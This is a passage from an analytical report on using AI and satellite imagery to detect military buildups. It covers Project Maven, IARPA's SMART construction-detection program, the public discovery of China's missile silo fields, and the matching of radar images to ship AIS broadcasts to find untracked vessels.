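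Neither comparison shows how quickly anyone found the targets. Armies prepare target lists long before a war, and Manson distinguishes these from "dynamic" targets, which move or which planners had not chosen in advance. The pace of strikes suggests that prepared lists mattered. Manson put the total at about 6,000 after ten days, and Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, put it at 13,000 after 38. After the first day, that works out to about 550 strikes a day through day ten and 250 a day from then on. Heavy use of a prepared list on the first day would produce this pattern, but so could a shortage of munitions or of remaining targets.

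### What carries over to detecting a buildup

These results measure how fast an army turns known kinds of objects into targets. A defender watching for a buildup needs to notice something new, often in peacetime, and work out what it means. Characterization alone can take months, so saving hours in targeting would barely shorten the delay.

Triage, a quick first sort of the images, helps much more. Suppose the 84 and 60 percent figures describe the share of real objects that people and software find. Analysts who view 4 percent of the footage would then find about 3 percent of the objects in it, while software that checks all of it would find 60 percent. Even a mediocre detector can therefore help a great deal with footage that nobody would otherwise view. NGA analysts sorted through 40 percent more imagery in a year with help from computer vision, according to Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding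 Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's Whitworth Says*. This gain is far smaller than the hundredfold reduction in staff at Scarlet Dragon, but it comes from the agency's daily work. NGA expects its data to roughly triple over five to ten years, or grow by 12 to 25 percent a year, so analysts would have to keep improving to catch up.

Triage also creates its own queue. Whitworth said in 2025 that NGA was getting millions of detections a day. At ten seconds each, checking a million detections would take about 350 eight-hour shifts. Analysts therefore have to filter them by place, type or score, and a filter by place favors sites that someone already considers important.

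Counting objects in images also works well for detecting a buildup, as researchers at Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation showed at Natanz, an Iranian nuclear site. Iran was building a hall for assembling centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, inside a mountain where satellites could not see it. The researchers used Orbital Insight's software to count vehicles in 84 satellite images from May 2018 to May 2021. They found that construction had begun between August 30 and September 14, 2020, and that the number of vehicles rose ninefold over the next three months. From this and other signs, such as hardened roads and a new parking lot, they estimated that the hall was 18 to 24 months from completion.

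The Natanz study is a good example of monitoring, but the researchers already knew which site to examine and that it was nuclear. The study's 84 images over three years averaged about one every 13 days, few enough for a person to count the vehicles by hand. The software saved labor and made the counts consistent, but it probably did not lead to a much earlier discovery. It would save more time for an agency that had to count vehicles at thousands of sites every day.

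Software can also send an alert when a count at a watched site changes. According to DeepLearning.AI, Maven can detect a buildup of equipment that may mean a base is new or newly active. This is the closest Maven comes to warning of a buildup. It should work best for an army, because Maven already recognizes tanks and trucks, and less well for a weapons plant under construction, which may contain neither.

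The US military built a separate warning tool, Raven Sentry, to predict where insurgents might attack in Afghanistan. *Raven Sentry*, an article from the US Army War College, explains that the tool combined satellite images with news reports, social media and environmental data. Its developers trained it on three databases of past attacks, and it sent a warning when several unusual signs coincided in an area that analysts had named in advance. By October 2020 it was about 70 percent accurate, according to The Decoder. AI can therefore do more for warning than count objects, but Raven Sentry had many earlier attacks to learn from, and a defender has few or no past examples of a new kind of buildup.

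### Known and unknown places

Susan Kalweit, then NGA's director of analysis, divided her analysts' time by whether they knew the place and whether they knew the activity. Up to half went to familiar activity in places everyone was already watching, and less than 10 percent to unfamiliar activity in unfamiliar places, as Lopez reports in *Artificial Intelligence Can Free Imagery Analysts to Focus More on the Unknown*. That leaves roughly 40 percent for the two mixed cases.

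| | Familiar activity | Unfamiliar activity |
|---|---|---|
| **Watched place** | Up to 50% of analysts' time. Software can count objects and send alerts. | Software can flag an odd count, but a person has to explain it. |
| **Unwatched place** | Detectors can find known objects if someone runs them there. | Under 10% of analysts' time. Detectors have no labels for what is there. |

Kalweit wanted software to take over routine monitoring so that people could spend more time on the unknown. If it freed all of the time in the first cell and analysts moved that time to the last, the share spent on unfamiliar activity in unfamiliar places could rise from 10 to 60 percent. This may be the most important thing Maven could do for warning, and the software would not need to interpret unfamiliar buildings to do it. The published results for Maven don't show whether analysts' time has shifted this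 way. NGA could instead have used the time to monitor more known sites or to meet the growing demand for targets.

Errors also do more harm in a peacetime search than in a battle. Manson reports an argument that more detector mistakes are tolerable in a naval war, because civilian ships would have had time to leave and almost every ship still there would be hostile. Almost everything in a peacetime search is harmless.

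### Automated reports and global change detection

NGA treats targeting and warning as separate tasks. It calls Maven its main targeting program. ASPEN, a five-year program that began in May 2023, is meant to speed up NGA's analysis for warning. NGA wants ASPEN both to monitor known behavior at known places and to search for unknown behavior at unknown places.

The agency has also automated some of its reporting. Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'* reports that by June 2025 it was sending out intelligence products made without human involvement, each labeled "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). The label shows whether a machine interpreted the image, distributed the report or did both. This automation can remove the wait for an analyst to write a report. The time saved may be small for urgent findings, because NGA already had a 24-hour operations center that passed on news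 by voice within seconds or minutes, according to a 2024 speech by its director, Whitworth. It could be much larger for routine changes that analysts would not have had time to report. Whitworth also named warning as one of the areas where a person may need to double-check the model, which would put an analyst back in the process for the most serious findings.

In July 2026, NGA asked companies for AI that could monitor the whole world for meaningful changes, search past images on demand, and keep improving, according to *NGA Launches CSO Seeking AI-Powered Global Foundation GEOINT Change Detection Solutions* (Vance, 2026). The request came from NGA's mapping work, although the tool sounds like what a defender would need to search for an unknown buildup. The agency receives hundreds of approved requests for map updates each year, and finding where the ground has changed still takes a lot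 of labor.

A tool for updating maps could still help with warning, since a new road into an empty valley matters to both mapmakers and intelligence analysts. But mapmakers can wait months for an update and care equally about highways and missile bases, while a warning analyst needs to find a new missile base among all the new highways within days. NGA may have classified tools that already do this. Its public request shows only that, in mid-2026, the agency was still looking for a better way to find changes worldwide for its maps.

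## Searching for new construction: the SMART program and China's missile silos

IARPA, another US agency, had already spent years on a closely related problem when NGA asked companies for worldwide change detection in 2026. Its SMART program began work in 2021 and paid several teams to write software that searches large areas for new construction without any hint of where it is. The targets were ordinary buildings such as factories, apartment blocks and schools, but a defender looking for an unknown weapons plant would have to run the same kind of search, so SMART is the most direct public test of whether machines can detect a buildup. Also in 2021, researchers searching commercial images by eye found three fields of missile silos under construction in northern China, a human result that can be compared with SMART's.

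Besides the shortage of analysts, IARPA (2022) justified the program by noting that existing software usually handled images from only one source. Jack Cooper, who managed SMART, expected the algorithms to be good enough to free analysts for more important work, but not perfect. IARPA is bolder on its program page, where it promises "erasing strategic surprise."

### What counted as a site

A SMART site covers more than 8,000 square meters, slightly more than a soccer field. The area includes all the land the builders disturb, so a small building with a large construction yard can qualify. Goldberg and colleagues list the kinds of construction the software should report, including power plants, warehouses, malls, hospitals and churches. The software should ignore single-family houses, golf courses, solar farms, and roads or parking lots with no new building beside them. According to MeriTalk,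 IARPA wanted software that could search a broad area and divide an activity into stages, not fine-grained object recognition.

Each site goes through four phases:

- **No activity:** the land before work begins.
- **Site preparation:** crews clear and shape the ground.
- **Active construction:** foundations and buildings go up.
- **Post-construction:** all visible work has ended.

The organizers had planned a longer list of phases, but people could not reliably tell the finer ones apart in the available images.

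The teams worked with four sources of imagery. The last column of this table shows how many pixels the smallest qualifying site would fill.

| Source | Pixel size | Time between images | Pixels in an 8,000 m² site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat 8 | 30 m in color | 15 days | 9 |
| Sentinel-2 | 10 m | 5–10 days | 80 |
| Planet | 3–5 m | 1 day | 320–890 |
| WorldView | 0.3–0.5 m in black and white | 1–6 months | at least 32,000 |

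The WorldView interval is so long because it describes typical places that no customer had asked the older WorldView satellites to watch.

To score the software, the organizers needed to know where construction had happened. Government databases of building projects were often incomplete or unavailable, so annotators searched more than seven years of Google Earth images by hand. The most carefully labeled sites had a median of 35 dated observations. Construction lasted about two years on average, so annotators saw a typical site roughly once every three weeks. Even for these sites, they could not tell exactly which day construction began.

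The main measures of success were:

- **Probability of detection:** another name for recall.
- **False alarm rate:** the number of false alarms per unit of area.
- **F1 score:** a single number that combines precision *P* and recall *R*, equal to 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).
- **False-positive area:** the share of harmless land that the software wrongly marks as construction.
- **Date error:** the average difference in days between the true start of a phase and the software's estimate.

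The organizers added the area measure because the F1 score only counts detections. If software draws one outline around half a city, that counts as a single false alarm under F1, but an analyst would have to search the whole area to check it.

### How GeoWATCH searches

Kitware, an American software company, led one of the five teams and published its system, called GeoWATCH. Crall, Greenwell and colleagues (2024), in *GeoWATCH for Detecting Heavy Construction in Heterogeneous Time Series of Satellite Images*, describe a search in two stages, a coarse one over the whole region and a closer look at the places it flags. In order, the software does the following:

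1. It gathers Landsat, Sentinel-2 and WorldView images of a region over almost eight years and converts them to 10-meter pixels.
2. It takes the median of each pixel over each calendar year, which leaves one image per sensor per year. Clouds and snow disappear if they cover a spot in fewer than half of the images.
3. A neural network gives every pixel in these yearly images a score for how likely it is that construction is under way.
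4. The software keeps each pixel's highest score from any year and draws outlines around areas that score above 0.375. It discards outlines smaller than 7,200 square meters or larger than 8 square kilometers.
5. It averages the scores inside each outline for each year and drops the years that fall below 0.3. The remaining years give a rough start and end.
6. It then examines each outline at 2 meters per pixel, using every available WorldView image and the least cloudy Sentinel-2 image from each month. Here the network also labels the phase of construction.
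7. It rejects outlines that still look doubtful. For the rest, the start date is the first image labeled as site preparation, and the end date is the last image labeled as active construction.

The coarse stage saves a lot of work, because a square kilometer has 25 times as many pixels at 2-meter resolution as at 10-meter resolution. A missile field that covers 1,000 square kilometers far exceeds the size limit for one outline, so at best the software would report it as many separate small sites, and someone would have to notice that they belonged together.

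### Finding construction in retrospect

GeoWATCH found sites by looking back over complete years. Kitware's own *IARPA SMART Project Builds on Construction Detection Mission* (2024) describes tracking a building's progress as easy in hindsight and learning what is being built right now as the harder goal. Using a yearly median makes the difference between the two large.

An agency running the same coarse search live might compute a new median each January. Bare earth changes a year's median only if it appears in more than half of that year's clear images. If crews clear a site in March, most of the year's images show bare earth, and the agency sees the change in January, ten months later. If they clear it in August, most images still show untouched land, so the change doesn't appear until the next year's median, about 17 months after the work began. With clear images spread evenly through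 the year, the delay ranges from 6 to 18 months and averages 12.

This delay comes from a setting the team chose for a test on old images, and an agency could change it. A median of the latest three months, updated continuously, would show cleared ground after about six weeks. With 60 percent cloud cover, a Sentinel-2 pass every five days would give about seven clear images over three months, which is enough for a rough median. The shorter period would also produce more false alarms from plowed fields, floods and melting snow, which a full year of images helps to filter out.

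A yearly median also removes anything brief. An army camp that stands for three months appears in about a quarter of the year's images, so the median shows an empty field. SMART later tested the teams on short-lived events. Kitware's *GeoWATCH Overview* gives as examples Renaissance fairs and Burning Man, a festival that fills part of the Nevada desert for about a week each summer. From above, such a festival resembles a military camp in many ways.

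Other SMART software also used images taken after the date it was assessing. *WATCH* (Greenwell, Crall and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on Kitware's system, describes a model that compares 11 images spread over the three years before and the three years after that date. A live monitor would have only the earlier images. The satellite company BlackSky built Smartflow, the cloud system on which all the teams ran their software, and also developed its own detector. *Smartflow* (McVicar, Avant and colleagues, 2025) reports that the detector uses images from the beginning, middle and end of a series. The tests were realistic in another way, because the software received only a region and a time frame and had to find its own images and cope with clouds and bad data.

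For the same reason, SMART's date error doesn't measure detection delay. Software given images of a whole project, from bare field to finished warehouse, might date the first groundwork to within ten days, but that doesn't show how soon it would have raised an alert. To measure the delay, the testers would have to feed in images one at a time and record when the software first reported the site. In 2023 Goldberg and colleagues listed this kind of processing, in small batches as new images arrive, among the program's goals. They also wrote that dating the phases and predicting when construction would end both remained difficult.

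### How well the software did

Greenwell and colleagues tested three versions of their model on 17 regions, using only the free images from Landsat 8 and Sentinel-2. The best version averaged an F1 score of 43 percent. It scored 71 percent in Bahrain, zero in the Peruvian region, and between 8 and 59 percent in the five American regions. A version trained from scratch on the satellite images alone averaged 31 percent. Adding other data, such as land cover maps, raised the average to 36 percent. The best version had also gone through many rounds of training as the project developed.

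If precision and recall are equal, an F1 score of 43 percent means the software finds 43 percent of the sites and 57 percent of its detections are wrong. The same score could come from a recall of 76 percent and a precision of 30 percent, which would suit a defender better because an analyst can dismiss a false alarm but never sees a site the software missed. On average, the software wrongly marked 2.5 percent of the harmless land. In a country of 1 million square kilometers, about the size of Egypt, that would be 25,000 square kilometers, roughly the area of Vermont. Bahrain had the best F1 score but also the largest false-positive share, at 11.5 percent.

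These scores understate what is possible now. WATCH has 2 million parameters, which is tiny by the standards of 2026, and the team trained it on a single graphics card. Crall and colleagues report that their scores rose over 18 months of further training, both on familiar regions and on regions the testers had kept secret. In 2022, after a first phase that tested the teams on more than 100,000 images covering about 90,000 square kilometers, Kitware's head of AI, Anthony Hoogs, called the problem "certainly far from solved," in remarks that Space Today reproduced. Kitware says its team had exceeded its targets for detecting construction by the end of the program's second phase.

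SMART's software can't shorten anyone's detection delay until another agency adopts it. The program's third and last phase was meant to move the search technology into other government programs, according to SatNews' *BlackSky Spectra® space-based AI platform selected by IARPA* (2024). IARPA's page lists SMART as "in transition."

### How many ordinary sites a monitor must dismiss

Even perfect software would report mostly warehouses and apartment blocks. SMART's larger dataset gives a rough idea of how many, with more than 28,500 construction sites in 84 regions that total about 183,000 square kilometers. Goldberg and colleagues give dates only for their smaller dataset, which runs from January 2014 to August 2021. If the larger one covers the same period, about 20 new sites appeared each year for every 1,000 square kilometers.

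The regions are almost certainly busier than average. If the same rate held across the world's 149 million square kilometers of land, 3 million large construction sites would appear each year. Even at the minimum size, these sites would cover 24,000 square kilometers a year. Satellite studies estimate that all urban land grew by only about 10,000 square kilometers a year between 1985 and 2015. Some construction replaces older buildings, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The regions vary a lot. One around Dubai had more than 250 sites in about 400 square kilometers, four times the density of the larger dataset, while the test regions in the first phase also included untouched Amazon rainforest, according to ActuIA's *Focus on SMART, IARPA's program to identify and monitor large-scale construction*.

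Suppose a defender watches a country of 1 million square kilometers that starts five secret weapons plants in a year. The table shows how much ordinary construction there would also be in the country, at the density in SMART's dataset and at a tenth of that density.

| | SMART's density | One tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary new sites per year | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| Ordinary sites per weapons plant | 4,000 | 400 |
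| Time to check them all, at 10 minutes each | 3,300 hours | 330 hours |

With perfect software, about two full-time analysts could check every new site in the left-hand column. Software with precision and recall of 43 percent would also produce about 20,000 alerts, but 11,400 of them would not be construction, and it would find only two of the five plants. The defender would check more than 9,000 alerts for each plant found.

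An intelligence agency could handle this number of alerts, since covering all of China at SMART's density would take about 18 analysts. Identifying each site in ten minutes is harder. An analyst can recognize a shopping mall with its parking lot in that time, but a missile factory and a tractor factory can look the same while builders are still putting up the walls. If even 5 percent of the 20,000 sites remained ambiguous, the agency would have to look for five plants among 1,000 candidates a year, and each candidate might take weeks to investigate.

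Software that could identify a building's type would shorten the list. *Geospatial-Temporal Sensemaking of Remote Sensing Activity Detections with Multimodal Large Language Model* (Ramirez, Overman and colleagues, 2026) turns SMART's labels into questions and answers for training a model that reads both images and text. The model is meant to write conclusions such as "this completed building is likely a data center." About 27 percent of the observations in SMART's data that have a building type are industrial. A model that reliably identified these would remove almost three-quarters of the list, but it would also remove any weapons plant that looked like a shopping center.

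### Searching for a known shape

The problem is much easier when the defender knows what the target looks like. In 2017 researchers at the University of Missouri published a test using Chinese surface-to-air missile sites, which often have a distinctive pattern of launch pads around a central radar. They trained a neural network on images of known sites and used it to search about 90,000 square kilometers along China's southeastern coast. The software ranked the most promising places, and people checked them.

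The ranked list cut the average time people took to search the area from about 60 hours to 42 minutes, making the search more than 80 times faster. Accuracy stayed about the same, at roughly 90 percent.

Even the unaided searchers covered 1,500 square kilometers an hour, while Maxar's estimate for reviewing its own images works out to about 180 square kilometers a day. A person looking for one large, unusual shape can skim past nearly everything else. The software also had an easier task than SMART's, since it looked for finished sites in single images instead of tracking changes to a patch of ground over time.

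### China's silo fields

For decades, China had only about 20 silos for its long-range nuclear missiles. In 2020 and 2021 it began building about 320 more in three remote fields. Daily commercial images covered the land the whole time, and private researchers and an analyst at a US Air Force institute used commercial images to find the fields.

They had a good idea of what to look for. China had been building a small number of silos at a missile training area near Jilantai, in Inner Mongolia. In February 2021 Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research group in Washington, reported at least 16 there. Crews had put up domed shelters over some of the excavations. The shelters kept out the weather and hid the work from satellites, but they were conspicuous. Each was tens of meters across and spanned ten or more pixels in Planet's daily images.

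Decker Eveleth, a researcher working with Jeffrey Lewis at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, searched satellite images of China's northern deserts and found similar shelters near Yumen, in Gansu province. *The Washington Post* published the discovery on June 30, 2021. There were about 120 construction sites, roughly 3 kilometers apart in a nearly regular grid. The researchers also saw trenches that probably held communication cables, new roads, and what looked like underground launch centers.

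Matt Korda of FAS found another field near Hami, in Xinjiang. Then Roderick Lee of the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute found one near Ordos, in Inner Mongolia. Researchers later estimated the start dates below from older images.

| Field | First groundwork | Publication | Time between them | Silos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yumen | March 2020 | June 30, 2021 | 15–16 months | 120 |
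| Hami | March 2021 | July 26, 2021 | almost 5 months | 110 |
| Ordos | April or May 2021 | August 12, 2021 | 3–4 months | 90 |

Collecting imagery accounts for almost none of the delay in detecting the silo field at Yumen. Planet's daily passes would have produced a clear image within about two days on average, and probably sooner over a desert. The image then sat in an archive for more than a year. Part of that wait was unavoidable, because the first weeks showed only disturbed ground and nobody could have identified a silo field until shelters stood at several sites.

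The shorter delays at Hami and Ordos don't necessarily mean that the researchers had become faster. The discovery at Yumen helped mainly by giving people a reason to look for more fields. Once it was public, several people searched at about the same time, and they would have found any field that was there, whether it was three months old or three years old. Hami and Ordos happened to be new.

A yearly search like GeoWATCH's could have flagged the earliest work at Yumen in January 2021, about six months before the *Post*'s article. But it would not have flagged Hami or Ordos until January 2022, months after people had found them. A three-month median could have flagged all three fields before researchers found them, if the software recognized silos as construction. That is uncertain because SMART's examples were mostly ordinary buildings.

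Because the silos were laid out in a grid, software could also have missed many of them and still revealed the field. Yumen covers about 1,100 square kilometers. At a tenth of SMART's density, which is still probably high for a desert, an area that size would gain about two new construction sites a year. Software that found only 43 percent of the silos would have marked about 50 places there. An analyst looking at a map of new detections would almost certainly have noticed that cluster, whereas a single weapons plant on the edge of a city would not produce one.

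The pattern alone would not have shown what the site was for, because wind farms in the same deserts also stand in regular rows. Some Chinese commentators suggested that Yumen was a wind farm. The shelters made that unlikely, since wind turbines don't need them, and the site's resemblance to Jilantai pointed to missiles. The Chinese government neither confirmed nor denied that it was building missile silos.

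American officials indicated that they already knew about the buildup. After the Hami report, US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, posted that the public had discovered "what we have been saying all along." It did not say when it had first identified the fields. The Pentagon's annual report on China's military, published in November 2021, confirmed that China was building at least three silo fields. The 15 to 16 months at Yumen are therefore the delay for the public and for any government that relied on public information. The US government may have known much sooner from its own satellites and intercepts.

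The public discovery still came before China finished building the silos. Workers removed the last shelter at Yumen in February 2022, about eight months after the *Post*'s article, which suggests that the most sensitive construction was complete by then. The Pentagon later judged that China had probably completed all three fields during 2022 and had put missiles in at least some of the silos.

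## Finding untracked ships by combining radar images with other data

A single weapons plant might not stand out in images the way the silo field at Yumen did, so a defender would probably have to compare the images with other records, such as shipments, radio signals or building permits. Analysts call this data fusion. Project Maven also combines many feeds, but outsiders can't check how often it does so correctly.

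Ships provide a public test of detection methods. Most large ships broadcast their identity and position, and radar satellites can detect them even when they don't. Researchers can compare the two records to count the ships that appear only on radar.

Ships broadcast their positions through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which was originally designed to prevent collisions. A crew can turn AIS off or send a false position. *Pairing AIS with RF* (Grimm, Jongman and colleagues, 2026) describes a Malaysian-flagged oil tanker that faked its position in 2023, a tactic tankers use to load Iranian oil in violation of US sanctions. People often call ships missing from AIS "dark vessels."

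### Matching radar images to broadcasts

The largest study of this kind is Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024), *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, which appeared in *Nature*. Several of its researchers work at Global Fishing Watch, a nonprofit that publishes data on activity at sea. They used Sentinel-1 radar images from 2017 to 2021 covering more than 15 percent of the ocean, an area with over three-quarters of all industrial activity at sea. Together with optical images of offshore structures, the imagery came to 2 petabytes, or 2 million gigabytes. The team compared the ships in it with 53 billion AIS positions, in these steps:

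1. A program looks for bright spots, because a metal ship reflects radar much more strongly than water does. It calculates the average brightness *μ* around each pixel and the standard deviation *σ*, which measures how much the brightness varies. It marks the pixel if its brightness exceeds *μ* + *nσ*. The team set *n* between 14 and 24, depending on the satellite and the period.
2. A neural network examines a small image of each spot, rejects false detections and estimates the object's length.
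3. The software works out where each broadcasting ship probably was when the satellite took the image. A broadcast rarely comes at exactly that moment, so the software uses the positions before and after it, along with patterns from a year of ship movements, to make a map of likely positions.
4. It gives every possible pair of a radar detection and a broadcasting ship a score, *p* × *L*<sub>detect</sub> × *L*<sub>match</sub>. Here *p* is how likely the ship was to be at that spot, *L*<sub>detect</sub> is the chance that radar would have detected it, and *L*<sub>match</sub> is lower when the ship's listed length disagrees with its length on radar.
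5. It accepts the best pair, removes both members from the list and repeats until no remaining pair reaches a minimum score.
6. The radar detections left over are ships with no known broadcast. Another network judges whether each ship is a fishing vessel from its length and surroundings, such as the water depth and the distance to port.

The minimum score for a match has a large effect on the result. If it is too high, the software counts some broadcasting ships as untracked. If it is too low, the software matches untracked ships to other ships' broadcasts. The team estimated that about 17 million broadcasting ships should have shown up in the images, and chose the score that produced 17 million matches. The two kinds of error should then roughly cancel out in the total, which is good enough for a global statistic but doesn't help a coast guard decide whether to chase a particular ship.

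The broadcasts also make it possible to estimate how many ships the program missed, which is unknown in most searches for hidden things. The researchers checked whether the program had found ships that broadcast within two minutes of a radar image. It found more than 95 percent of those over 50 meters long and around 80 percent of those between 25 and 50 meters, but it missed most ships under 15 meters. False alarms made up at most about 2 percent of its detections.

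Analysts can use this measure of recall to estimate how many ships appear in neither record. If radar detects 80 percent of broadcasting ships of a certain size, then 80 silent ships of that size on radar suggest that about 100 are present. Kroodsma and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar*, combined the two sources in this way to estimate the size of fishing fleets in the Pacific and Indian Oceans. The estimate depends on radar detecting silent ships as easily as broadcasting ones. It would be too low if more of the silent ships had wooden hulls, which are harder for radar to detect.

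### How many ships go untracked

Paolo and colleagues found about 63,300 ships in the study area at any moment, a little under half of them fishing vessels. Between 72 and 76 percent of the industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking data, compared with 21 to 30 percent of other ships. Europe and Asia appear to have similar amounts of fishing in the tracking data alone, but with radar included, Asia has 70 percent of the world's fishing vessels. The densest fishing from 2017 to 2019 was west of the Korean Peninsula, where earlier maps had shown almost none.

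Most of these ships were probably not hiding. Many countries don't require small or medium-sized vessels to carry AIS, and satellites receive the signals poorly in crowded waters. Most of the untracked cargo ships and tankers in Asia were in places with poor reception. For this reason, *DarkVesselNet* (2026) recommends against calling an unmatched radar detection a dark vessel unless the researchers publish their matching rule. *SAR Vessel Detection and Gross Tonnage Estimation from Heterogeneous Datasets* (2026) describes software that estimates a ship's type and tonnage from the radar image, which helps show whether the ship should have been broadcasting.

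Two studies in *Science* looked at marine protected areas, where untracked fishing is more suspicious. *Global patterns and drivers of untracked industrial fishing* (Seguin, Le Manach and colleagues, 2025) detected industrial fishing vessels in 47 percent of coastal protected areas between 2022 and 2024, and 67 percent of the detections were untracked. *Little-to-no industrial fishing occurs in fully and highly protected marine areas* (Raynor, Orofino and colleagues, 2025) found only one fishing vessel per 20,000 square kilometers, a ninth of the density in unprotected national waters.

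These results are compatible because Raynor's team studied only areas that ban industrial fishing, while many of the areas in Seguin's study allow it. An area can also have a fishing vessel at some point in three years and still be empty on most days. *Most industrial fishing in marine protected areas goes unmonitored*, by Seguin and Mouillot of the first team, adds that the untracked share was about the same inside protected areas as outside. If most untracked crews had switched off AIS to poach, the share should have been higher inside. It did reach 80 percent in areas in the strictest official category, so some crews there may have been hiding.

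Global Fishing Watch's *An AI Breakthrough in Ocean Monitoring* describes a newer dataset, based on Sentinel-2 optical images, that has about three times as many vessels as the *Nature* study and covers 30 percent more ocean. Optical images can show some boats under 10 meters long, and wooden and fiberglass hulls that radar often misses, but only in daylight and clear weather. According to the group's *A Research Roadmap* (2026), by early 2026 it was also processing about 2 million square kilometers of Planet images a day, enough to cover the world's coastal waters every one to three weeks. It had begun testing AI agents that watch for suspicious behavior, such as a ship turning off its transponder near a marine reserve. Human analysts review everything the agents flag.

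### From a tip to a sharp image

A radar image with 20-meter resolution can show that a ship is present but usually not what it is doing. Radio signals reveal even less. A ship that turns off AIS usually keeps using its navigation radar and other radios, and satellites can locate these transmissions to within about a kilometer. Unseenlabs, a French company that sells such data, found that 92 percent of the vessel activity near the disputed Spratly Islands was missing from AIS, according to Critical Comms' *Space-based RF detection reports hidden vessel activity in disputed waters* (2026). Unseenlabs' satellites also followed a Chinese Coast Guard ship through a 45-minute gap in its AIS broadcasts. But a radio signal doesn't normally identify the ship, so identifying it requires a picture.

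Operators find untracked ships by tipping and cueing. *An Automated Tip-and-Cue Framework for Optimized Satellite Tasking and Visual Intelligence* (Weissman, Ivry and Cohen, 2025) defines a tip as an alert with a place, a time and a priority, and a cue as the imaging order that follows. The software it describes forecasts where each ship should be and issues a tip if the ship is more than 3 kilometers from the forecast position. It then writes the cue, chooses a satellite and a time, and runs AI models on the resulting image. Anything unusual in the image can become a new tip.

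A simulated test of the scheduling used the real orbits of three commercial satellites on one day in March 2024. The satellites passed over the area 26, 43 and 95 minutes after the software stopped accepting tips, and each pass lasted less than 90 seconds. The simulation accepted passes with any amount of cloud, so real waits for a usable picture would often be longer.

Measured times are rare, and the best published one comes from Operation Nightwatch, a campaign against illegal fishing in the waters of the Marshall Islands, which cover more than 2 million square kilometers. Vantor's *Marshall Islands' "Operation Nightwatch" strengthens maritime sovereignty* reports an average of four hours between the first detection of a ship and an aircraft crew's visual check. Vantor sold the system, so it has an interest in a good result, but four hours is plausible for radar scans in the early morning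 and a flight later the same day.

Vantor's software automatically ordered the radar scans and then pointed high-resolution optical satellites at the ships that seemed to be dark. People planned the patrols, flew the aircraft and decided what to do about each ship. The system detected 43 vessels, and the team narrowed them down to six priority targets. The four hours include the flight, so the satellites probably accounted for less than four hours of the delay.

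Other projects aim to shorten particular steps:

- The Canadian company MDA Space has designed a pair of radar satellites called CHORUS. The first scans a wide area, and the second takes sharp images of whatever the first one finds. The second satellite will follow 60 minutes behind, according to Next Spaceflight, which listed the launch for the last quarter of 2026 at the earliest. A ship traveling at 15 knots covers 28 kilometers in that time, so the operator will have to predict where it is going.
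- A project at the European Space Agency aims to reduce an operator's work on each tip from minutes to seconds by automating the collection of follow-up images.
- On the small satellite CogniSAT-6, software finds ships on board, compares them with those from an earlier pass and transmits only the ones that have changed. This cuts the data from gigabytes to kilobytes. Castro Traba, Hendrix and colleagues (2026), in *In-orbit demonstration of object-based change detection applied to the maritime domain*, report precision and recall above 80 percent. The satellite doesn't yet order a follow-up image by itself.

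### Activity-based intelligence

Tipping and cueing starts with a sensor that has noticed something odd. A buildup may produce nothing that looks odd to any one sensor. Activity-based intelligence is a method for such cases, in which analysts look for unknown actors by matching many kinds of data on place and time. Atwood (2015), in *Activity-Based Intelligence*, an article in the US military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, sets out its four principles:

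- **Georeference to discover.** Every record gets a place and a time as soon as someone collects it, whether it is an image, an intercepted call or an informant's report.
- **Integrate before exploitation.** Analysts put the records on one map before anyone studies them in detail. In the traditional process, specialists study each source separately and an all-source analyst combines their conclusions at the end.
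- **Data neutrality.** No source counts for more merely because of its type. A vague report from an informant may be as useful as a sharp image.
- **Sequence neutrality.** A record that means nothing today may become important when another arrives, so the archive matters as much as the latest data.

Atwood illustrates the method with the Syrian government's chemical attack of August 21, 2013. The White House later said that in the three days before the attack, the United States had collected reports from human sources, intercepts and imagery of activities it associated with preparations for the attack. Atwood suggests that the agencies may have failed to combine this intelligence in time. An imagery analyst who saw people moving around a site might have dismissed it as routine, but an intercepted order to use chemical weapons would have given the same movement a different meaning.

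The example is hypothetical because Atwood doesn't know how the agencies handled the data, and analysts who already know about an attack can easily pick out the records that pointed to it. Published evidence from real use is mostly about targeting, as it is for Maven. The Mitchell Institute (2021), a US air power research group, credits the method with major changes in how the Air Force found Islamic State targets.

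In principle, the method suits an unknown buildup well. Traditional collection, as Atwood describes it, worked against the Soviet Union because Soviet bombers and missile units followed a doctrine that analysts had learned to recognize. A new kind of buildup has no doctrine to learn from. Its early signs might include a cleared field, a delivery of machine tools and a new radio transmitter, none of which would justify an investigation on its own. If all three appear within a kilometer of each other in the same month, an analyst has a reason to look there, even if nobody suspected the place beforehand. Sequence neutrality also helps with slow projects, because the delivery may have happened a year before anyone asked about it.

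But an analyst can recognize abnormal activity only after learning what is normal. In the waters west of the Korean Peninsula, fishing peaked every May, when China bans fishing in its own waters. Someone who began watching in April would have seen what looked like a sudden gathering of ships. The pattern can also change for unrelated reasons. Fishing there fell by 85 percent after North Korea closed its borders during the COVID-19 pandemic. A defender watching a fast-growing economy would have this problem everywhere, because the normal level of construction would keep changing.

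Sparse data cause a different kind of failure. Grimm and colleagues tried to match single radio detections to ships' AIS tracks using a statistical model. One detection contained too little information, so the first version's score depended mostly on the AIS track itself, and the model tended to pick ships with long tracks or ships that barely moved. A later version did better, picking the right ship in 86 percent of cases with several candidates, but a simple rule based on distance and time was right in 90 percent. These tests used simulated detections of cargo ships off the US coast, and the researchers had split the tracks wherever a ship was silent for more than about nine minutes. Real dark ships can be silent for much longer, so they would probably be harder to match.

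### How many matches happen by chance

With enough records, some will fall close together for no reason. At sea, the expected number of unrelated ships within a distance *r* of any point is

*d* × π*r*²,

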